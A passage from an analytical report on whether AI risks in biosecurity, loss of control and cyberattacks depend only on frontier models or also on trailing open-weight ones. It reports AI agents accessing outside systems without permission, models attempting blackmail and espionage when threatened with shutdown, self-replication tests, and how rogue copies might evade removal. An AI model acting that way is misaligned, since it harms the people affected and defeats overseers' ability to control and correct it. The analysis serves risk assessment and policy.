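Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they added after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

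A trial of this size could easily miss a 1.4-fold effect, which would mean about seven completions in the AI group instead of five. Chance alone often produces differences that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a huge uplift than against a modest one.

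The comparison is unusually close to OpenAI's definition of High. Participants with the internet but no AI had roughly the tools of 2021, which is OpenAI's baseline. Half of the participants came from biological fields, much like the novices with a basic technical background that OpenAI describes. Some of the models already had precautionary protections, including Claude Opus 4, which was available from the start, and GPT-5, which OpenAI rated High and which was available from 7 August. A company can therefore rate a model High as a precaution even though novices who use it for weeks may gain little that researchers can measure.

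But we can't tell from the trial what effect 2026 models would have. Some failures came from bad information, because the AI models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and reagents to use. Better models may fix this, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer such errors. Other failures involved skills that are hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

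The participants also differed from determined attackers. They had eight weeks, while Anthropic's novice threshold at the time assumed up to a year and some funding. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells, so practice with a chatbot might not have helped much. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and materials and simplifying some steps.

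Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A smaller 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten participants, found no significant difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in written and computer-based biology tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions against interpreting such scores without considering the tests' limitations. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this caution, because models that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

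The trial's age matters less for followers, because by January 2026 the best open-weight models were about as good as the trial's models on Epoch AI's index. If general ability is a fair guide, open-weight models at the start of 2026 probably gave novices a modest uplift at most. GLM-5.2 and later followers are beyond the range the trial covers.

### Materials and hands-on skill

Many biologists think that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, which a chatbot can't provide. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that better information may therefore not be enough, and recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. NTI calls the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work "a significant constraint".

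How much this objection reduces the risk depends on whether the obstacle is low odds or no chance at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice succeeds only if three things go right. The plan must be sound (probability *k*), the person must be able to carry it out (*h*), and the person must obtain the materials and somewhere to work (*m*). If these are independent, the chance of success is:

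*P* = *k* × *h* × *m*

Let *h* be 5% and *m* be 10%. If AI raises *k* from 10% to 40%, *P* rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. Practical obstacles keep both figures very low, but the chance of success is still four times higher. Among 1,000 people who tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 2, which matters for a harm that could kill thousands. If *h* or *m* were zero, raising *k* would not change *P*.

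The trial gives some evidence that *h* is not zero. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The trial did not test *m*, since everyone received the materials. Checks on who can buy them may therefore be the more reliable obstacle.

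AI could also raise *h*. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that researchers had checked AI-generated protocols in real laboratories, which suggests that the plans can work. But a plan that works for a trained researcher may not work for a novice, so this evidence bears more on *k* than on *h*.

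In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The case partly supports the view that only the leading models matter, since the users chose a leader's model and got some use out of it. But Anthropic could catch them only because Claude is a closed model.

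### Experts and novel agents

The objection that information is not enough without laboratory skill is much weaker for experts, who already have the skill and often the laboratory. Missing information may be their only obstacle.

In a trial of its own model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhD-level training write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans had flaws that kept the graders from judging them fully viable. No published trial has measured what AI adds to experts' lab work.

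Followers matter less for novel agents for now. Anthropic's results concern a model that the open-weight followers in CAISI's tests had not matched, and the CB-2 threshold requires more than Mythos 5 could do two months later. A state weapons programme might also prefer to steal a leader's model, or persuade one to help, rather than wait for a follower to catch up. The leader-only view is therefore more plausible for novel agents than for known ones.

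The view that trailing models add little risk becomes less plausible once a leader crosses CB-2. An expert who can get world-class specialist help from a downloaded model does not need the leader's newer one, even if that one is much better. Followers generally trail by four to eight months, which suggests they would cross CB-2 soon after the leader. But those estimates come mostly from tests of programming, hacking and general knowledge, and the lag could be much longer if CB-2 depends on private laboratory data.

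## Does loss of control depend only on the most capable models?

The risk of the largest losses of control depends mostly on the most capable models. To take control from humanity as a whole, an AI system would have to outmatch everyone trying to stop it, including people with better AI, so a model that trails the frontier is unlikely to do so. Smaller losses of control require only a fixed level of skill, which trailing models can reach. Unlike a pathogen, though, an escaped AI system faces opponents whose strength depends partly on frontier models.

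The view that only the most capable models matter for loss of control rests on three claims: that new kinds of misbehaviour appear first in those models, that if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can grow until followers no longer matter, and that seizing power requires superiority over rivals.

### Where misbehaviour appears first

Most publicly known cases from 2026 of AI agents accessing outside systems without permission involved models from leading companies, as in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. An August 2026 incident at Meta came from outside that group.

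One reason leading developers' agents are caught breaking out of test environments first is that they are the first able to do it. If this is the explanation, trailing developers' agents will start to do the same some months later.

Leaders also run more agents and watch them more closely. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. A company with fewer agents and no monitor would have fewer incidents and notice a smaller share of them. People who run downloaded models have no duty to report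 anything. The shortage of reports about followers is therefore weak evidence that their agents behave well.

In laboratory tests, harmful behaviour has not been limited to the most capable models. Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from many developers, including Google and Meta, into simulated companies, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, then learned of a threat to that goal or to its own survival. Nearly every model attempted blackmail or corporate espionage in some runs. The scenarios were artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

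Careless training can also produce a dishonest model at any level of ability. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory found that flaws in 1% to 5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest, including on subjects the flawed data did not cover. A trailing developer that checks its data less carefully than a leader could end up with a model that is both less capable and less trustworthy.

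The claim about misbehaviour is therefore more convincing for systems' capabilities than for their inclinations. Neither version of the claim shows that trailing developers' models are safe, because a capability or inclination that appears first in the leaders' models can appear later in others.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The argument about research feedback is stronger. So far, followers have stayed a few months behind, which has meant a moderate difference in capability. If feedback made progress much faster, the same lag would mean a much larger difference.

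If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. With a six-month lag, that ratio is about 2.8 if capability doubles every four months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 |
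| 12 days (ten times the 4-month pace) | About 1,000 | About 33,000 |

Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task a model can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, if the leader's model could manage tasks that take a person 16 hours, a model six months behind could manage tasks of between five and six hours. If the length doubled every month instead, the trailing model could manage only 15-minute tasks.

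The size of the factor depends on the unit, however. Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen by about 14 points a year, so a six-month gap is about 7 points. Economists who study research feedback sometimes treat capability as the exponential of that index, which makes the same gap a factor of about 1,100. The factor, whether 2.8 or 1,100, therefore doesn't show which of the two models would win a contest.

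It is more useful to measure how much extra computing power would make up for the weaker model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that one more index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies of the model. At that rate, someone with a model 7 points behind would need roughly three to eight times as much computing power to do the same amount of work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are old and combine two separate studies. Extra computing power also doesn't help with tasks that the weaker model cannot do at all, such as the full Chrome exploits that Kimi K3 never completed.

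In the table, the follower speeds up too and stays the same number of months behind. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows every month. Suppose the leader switches to doubling every month while a follower six months behind continues to double every four months. After six months the leader has gained six doublings and the follower one and a half, so the gap has grown from 2.8-fold to 64-fold. After a year it is about 1,400-fold.

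If the leading model pulls further ahead, the trailing model still reaches any fixed capability threshold on the same date, so a larger lead changes the outcome only for harms that depend on the gap between the models.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own research and development Claude does. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work measured, and none of it had reached AL5.

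These figures measure how much of the work AI does, and the speed of research may rise much less. If the 26% of work Claude leads took no time and people did the other 74% at the old pace, one task after another, the whole job would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do their 74% about 1.5 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people now review code more slowly than AI writes it. The real limit is looser, since many research tasks can run side by side.

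According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the blogger Todd similarly thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

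METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and concluded that it did not adequately support its case on automated research. METR's main complaint was that a survey of Anthropic's staff had a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI automated the research completely. The absence of any work at AL5 in the August index does not rule out such an acceleration.

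There is little independent evidence of how much AI research is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks, the main source of data, may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, so an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Evidence is also lacking for companies behind the frontier, because Anthropic's index covers only Anthropic, and a trailing company that had automated a quarter of its research would not have to tell anyone.

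### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

A modest speed-up would not give a leader an ever-growing lead. The lead would keep growing only if each improvement in AI led to enough further research to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no staff, chips or other outside inputs.

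Their model has a loop with three links. A more capable model adds to the research effort, the extra effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next model more capable. The loop sustains itself if the three links multiplied together exceed one:

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

*r* is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. *k* is the number of index points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, and they estimate it at 6.5. *u* is the proportional rise in research effort from a model one index point better, and its value is unknown. The product exceeds one only if *u* is more than about 15%.

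Suppose a one-point improvement in a model raises research effort by 15%. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to the next model, and the process can repeat without fading. If a one-point improvement raises research effort by only 9%, the next model gains a little over half a point, later gains are smaller still, and the acceleration dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent models is a 9% productivity gain per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026, compared with no clear gain when the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's models gained 16 index points over that period, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues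 think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last 4 would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite, as one sign of change, OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

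On 28 September 2026, two weeks after their paper, 22 researchers published a more worrying assessment, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI research is fully automated, a leading company that employs thousands of researchers could run the equivalent of millions on its computers.

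The outcome then depends on the return to research, which corresponds to *r* above. The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the paper uses historical data from three areas of AI research, which give central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research were fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This is the last row of the table above, where a six-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 33,000.

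The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself with the help AI now gives researchers, and find that it probably doesn't. The 22 authors ask what would happen if AI did all the research. Their estimates of the return to research do differ, which is important because, with full automation, a value of 1 is the borderline between steady progress and acceleration, and 1.2 is above it.

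InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists obstacles that the 22 authors accept could prevent an intelligence explosion: limits on hardware, research tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues add that some algorithms have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. AI might improve many such components quickly and then stall on the ones it cannot help with, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

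Spurts would affect followers differently from an explosion. If a leader raced ahead for six months and then hit a ceiling, a follower progressing at its usual pace would later reach the same ceiling, and the lead would shrink again. The leader would still have a large advantage in the meantime.

Acceleration could also be confined to areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It would then help little with tasks like running a government, but it might widen the lead in cyberattacks before it changed much else, because an attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works.

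A lead can also grow because a better model earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. Computing power would matter even more once AI did the research, since a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

The evidence so far supports the possibility of a runaway lead but does not show that one has begun. If one does begin, the view that only the leading models matter becomes much more plausible for every harm that depends on outmatching others.

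### Self-replication

Some dangerous kinds of autonomy may require only a fixed level of skill. The best-studied is self-replication, which Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines as an AI agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy its parameters, the program that lets it act, and the software both need to run. A system that can do this may survive after its operators switch off the original.

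AISI found that the success rate of leading models on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests use simplified, controlled settings, and a real escape would involve several steps in a row. If it took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But a system that could keep trying unnoticed would eventually succeed.

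Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 evaluation covered 18 leading and trailing models, 13 with open weights and 5 closed. It used the same three-level scale as the lab's biology tests: green for routine use with monitoring, yellow for stronger protections and controlled release, and red for a halt to development or release. On self-replication, most models were green, several reasoning models were yellow, and none was red. No model reached yellow for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

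Unlike the rest, the yellow models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Open-weight developers were already releasing such models, and the evaluation included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. This fits the idea that each developer crosses a fixed threshold as its models improve.

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 with 13 newer models, seven of them open-weight. Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the agent is under continuing threat of shutdown, because a system may behave differently when its survival is at stake. In the report's tests of hacking skills, the agents often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, and they rarely found their mistake and changed course. An escaped system would need to recover from mistakes constantly, so this weakness probably protected people more than any lack of technical knowledge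 did. The weakness may not last, since Astra repaired its own tools on AISI's Zero Energy range later that year.

Open weights change which step of an escape is hardest. A closed model would have to copy its weights, a very large file, out of a guarded data centre without anyone noticing. An open-weight model's parameters are already on public websites, so an agent running on one needs only a computer with enough memory and a way to keep paying for it. A trailing model with open weights therefore needs less skill to set up a copy of itself than a closed frontier model does.

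### Could a trailing rogue system survive?

To do lasting damage after copying itself, a rogue system would still have to keep running while people tried to shut it down. In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR considered AI agents that earn money, for example through online fraud, spend it on computing power and hide their copies among other customers' machines. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large.

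Even without a decisive barrier to copying, the number of copies grows only if new ones are added faster than defenders remove them. Suppose 100 copies are running. Each month defenders shut down 30% of them, and the survivors then earn enough to add one new copy for every two that remain. The number after a month is 100 × 0.7 × 1.5, or 105. At that rate, there are about 180 copies after a year. If a small improvement in detection lets defenders shut down 40% a month instead, the number falls to 90 after a month and to about 28 after a year.

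Neither rate depends directly on whether a better model exists. Removal depends on how hard cloud companies, banks and police look for the system, and better AI helps them only if they use it. Growth depends on what the system can earn, and a better model might matter more there. A rogue model that trails the frontier would have to compete for honest work with cheaper or more capable systems that customers can hire openly. It could turn to fraud and theft instead, but the most profitable targets are likely to have the best defences.

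The ARTEX attacks are the closest thing to a real test, and the results were mixed. The agents could break into poorly defended services by themselves, but they were easy to notice and earned nothing from cryptocurrency theft. A system that cannot earn money cannot pay to run copies of itself, so it would need stolen machines or stolen keys.

A trailing system could survive without beating the best defenders if it ran on computers that nobody competent monitors. Many organisations leave old servers running for years without updates. Defenders with excellent AI may also have more urgent things to do than hunt for a few dozen copies that cause little trouble, and copies that avoid attention could wait until a more capable model became available to download. The chance of survival therefore depends on how many neglected computers exist and whether anybody searches them.

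### Takeover and smaller harms

The leader-only view is mostly right about takeover. A rogue system that tried to disempower humanity would provoke an all-out response. People would use the leaders' best models against it, cloud companies would search all their data centres, and governments could seize hardware. A follower's model would have to overcome all of this despite being weaker than the leaders' models. At present that disadvantage might be modest, perhaps equivalent to needing three to eight times as much computing power, as estimated above, but the rogue system would also start with far fewer chips than its opponents. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a follower's model would have almost no chance.

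This conclusion assumes that the leaders' systems remain under human control. If the leader's system were out of control, defenders might have only followers' models to use against it. Loss of control would also be most likely at an accelerating leader, because people would have less time to check each new system before it began work on the next. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety, according to Mint. Whether that share is enough matters more for takeover risk than anything a follower does.

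The view that loss of control depends only on the most capable models fails for smaller harms. An agent does not need to outmatch the rest of the world to break into outside computers, delete a company's records or spend other people's money. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a trailing developer's agents could do the same once they were capable enough.

Defenders of that view would do better to accept that such accidents will happen and compare them with deliberate misuse. Criminals can already run the same open-weight model on purpose. If they direct a thousand copies at weakly defended networks, ten uncontrolled copies add about 1% to the attacks. Rogue followers would then add little risk compared with misuse of the same models, and protections against one would mostly work against the other.

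The comparison with criminals fails if uncontrolled copies behave differently. A thief usually wants the victim to keep operating and stops when the police get close, but an agent pursuing a badly specified goal might not be limited in either way. There is no public case of a rogue model behind the frontier causing deaths or losses on a catastrophic scale, so the argument that these harms could be catastrophic depends on what such models could do if they reached hospitals or power networks. The evidence for that is still weak, as it is for cyberattacks by people.

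### Seizing power

A contest for control of the whole world favours the leader, because winning requires outmatching opponents. InfoCom reports on 22 authors who argue that a small lead in AI could grow until one company or country has a decisive advantage, meaning that rivals can no longer resist it effectively, and could weaken the institutions that normally hold it in check. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about firms that start with only small differences in technical skill.

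The arithmetic above suggests roughly when this could happen. With a four-month doubling time, a government whose companies are six months behind can still offset much of the gap with more chips, more people and non-AI weapons. With a one-month doubling time, it might have only weeks to respond before the gap was too wide. No source establishes how large a lead would be decisive, and nuclear weapons could deter even a far more capable opponent.

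Close followers can reduce the danger that a leading developer uses its systems to take control of a country. If several developers are a few months apart, a leader that tried this would face opponents with systems nearly as good. People who worry mainly about concentrated power could therefore want followers to stay close, while those who worry mainly about biological weapons could want them to stay far behind.

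The view that only the most capable models matter is weaker for seizures of power within a single country, where a trailing model may be enough if it can do the work of officials, soldiers and censors. A ruler's staff could even download an open-weight model and modify it to obey him. A better model in another country would help the opposition only if its members could get access to it and the ruler could not cut them off.

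Followers may also influence a global contest they have no chance of winning. InfoCom reports a warning that the mere prospect of a decisive advantage could cause an international conflict. A country that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to act before the gap widened, perhaps by attacking the leader's data centres. It could start a war even if its own models were neither the best nor particularly dangerous.

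## Can defenders prepare before followers catch up?

Defenders can use the lag to fix a lot of software, but it is too short for much of the work that protects people from a biological attack. After Anthropic demonstrated a model with new hacking skills in April 2026, large software companies spent the following months fixing flaws. Volunteer-run projects still had a long backlog when a follower released a comparable open-weight model in August, and many owners of old equipment could not fix their equipment at all. In most 2026 tests, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to eight months, which is less time than it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine.

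### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in a leader's model and its wide availability as followers catch up. The first appearance warns society, which can use the period to prepare. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposed making the most of this period instead of trying to keep dangerous models away from attackers indefinitely.

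Toner objects that indefinite control has to cover more people every year, because the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that real nuclear controls were very costly, and were enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

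Toner still favours delaying the spread of a capability for a while, since that lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts would lengthen it too, by letting defenders start before the leader's model arrives. She doesn't claim the buffer will always be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

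*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of preparation that leave the AI models unchanged: avoidance, defence and remedy. In the case of an attack on a hospital's computers, avoidance makes people less likely to try it, for example through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through spare systems and repair plans.

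Some people make the stronger claim that the leader's own models can protect against anything weaker. Toner has heard people argue that GPT-6-level defence would stop GPT-5-level hacking, and that Claude 5 could help design vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. The claim is premise (b) of the leader-only argument, and it holds only if the better model finds the weaknesses a weaker one would exploit and people fix them before the weaker one arrives.

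The second requirement is a matter of arithmetic. If the lag is *L* months and defenders need *D* months, society is exposed for the difference:

exposure = *D* − *L* when *D* is longer than *L*, and zero otherwise

If defenders need six months to prepare and followers catch up in four, attackers have two months to use the capability before the defences are ready.

### Who got Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain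 critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

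In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the best available tools, and the programme, with about 200 members, reached very few of them directly. Most others would benefit only when a member fixed software they used.

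Some members fixed many flaws. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

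OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. It had already given verified access to thousands of security professionals and hundreds of teams, according to Quartz (2026). In June OpenAI extended this access to security companies, which could build a frontier model into products for their own customers (*Daybreak*, 2026). The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went only to defenders who accepted closer checks and monitoring.

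In August OpenAI described two levels of access for partners. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks that the target has authorised. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model, so a company that hires Accenture or IBM gets the findings but cannot use the model. This reaches more organisations than Glasswing's original design without giving each of them a capable hacking tool.

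By OpenAI's count, its scanning tool Codex Security had examined more than 30,000 codebases by June. Users had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's own automatic checks put the number above 500,000. Most of the fixes were probably minor, since Quartz's figure for serious flaws in May was just over 3,000.

Even a well-funded company may not fix everything quickly. OpenAI's researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protective barriers. When OpenAI described them in August, Google had fixed the first, but the second was still in confidential disclosure.

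### How much was unpatched when GLM-5.3 arrived

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, nearly five months after Glasswing began. In Anthropic's tests, it nearly matched Mythos Preview on Chrome exploits, so it is reasonable to say the buffer ended in August, at least for that skill.

The nearest count of unpatched flaws, from 8 September, covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) went through the public ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws it finds in such software. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had marked 202 of them (0.8%) as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck repeated the count in November and reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing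 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The true share of findings fixed was probably higher than 0.8%. Anthropic had put only 2,736 of the findings on its ledger by September, and the 202 fixes are about 7% of those. VulnCheck has counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of security flaws, more than twice the number marked fixed, which suggests that the ledger omits some fixes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly patched in their own products.

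That hidden part is large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October, and the company rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as serious. These figures count flaws found, but nobody outside the partner companies can check how many the partners fixed.

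Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had reported in open-source software and rated serious, and confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanning service, according to VulnCheck. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers did not have to wait for a follower to match it.

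### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Mythos Preview could produce reports of software flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write to the maintainers, who then design and test a patch. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

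Open-source projects often have few maintainers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project pays security researchers to check reports and prepare fixes before a maintainer sees them. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of completed patches.

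Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Anthropic's customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't need to go through volunteers.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. ExploitBench gives models a similar starting point. A follower that is poor at finding flaws can therefore still use those found by a leader's model to attack anyone who updates late. So far this has been rare for Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck knew of real attacks using only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws.

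Unfixed flaws are also a risk because other people can find them. Anthropic's ledger had 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. If independent researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with a capable open-weight model probably can too.

Some defences avoid this backlog because they don't depend on finding each flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, people who had not yet logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code, even when an administrator had disabled the feature. The maintainers moved a check earlier, Claude found two ways around it, and a second round of changes closed them. The work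 cut the code that strangers can reach by about a fifth. Any undiscovered flaws in that fifth became harder for attackers to exploit, whatever model they use.

### Old systems and neglected basics

Project Glasswing does little for an organisation whose equipment no longer receives patches. In its annual report for 2026, the NCSC warned about systems in energy and other critical sectors that were never designed to be on the internet. One security executive said in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* that older industrial systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. Because those flaws are already known, a model that is better at finding flaws would not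 help much.

Many current attacks don't need a software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers who use tools like ARTEX mostly rely on default or leaked passwords and badly configured services. Four more months to prepare may not lead an organisation to change a default password it has kept for ten years. For such organisations, the length of the lag matters less than whether anyone makes them fix these problems.

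The NCSC's advice of December 2026, which followed the Zero Energy results, is mostly about these basics. Peter Haigh told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take services off the internet if they don't need to be online, and keep tested backups. They should take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them, and Help Net Security adds that until then they should assume an attacker may already be inside. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. The NCSC also suggests planting fake passwords where no legitimate user would look, so that an AI agent that tries one sets off an alarm and wastes its time.

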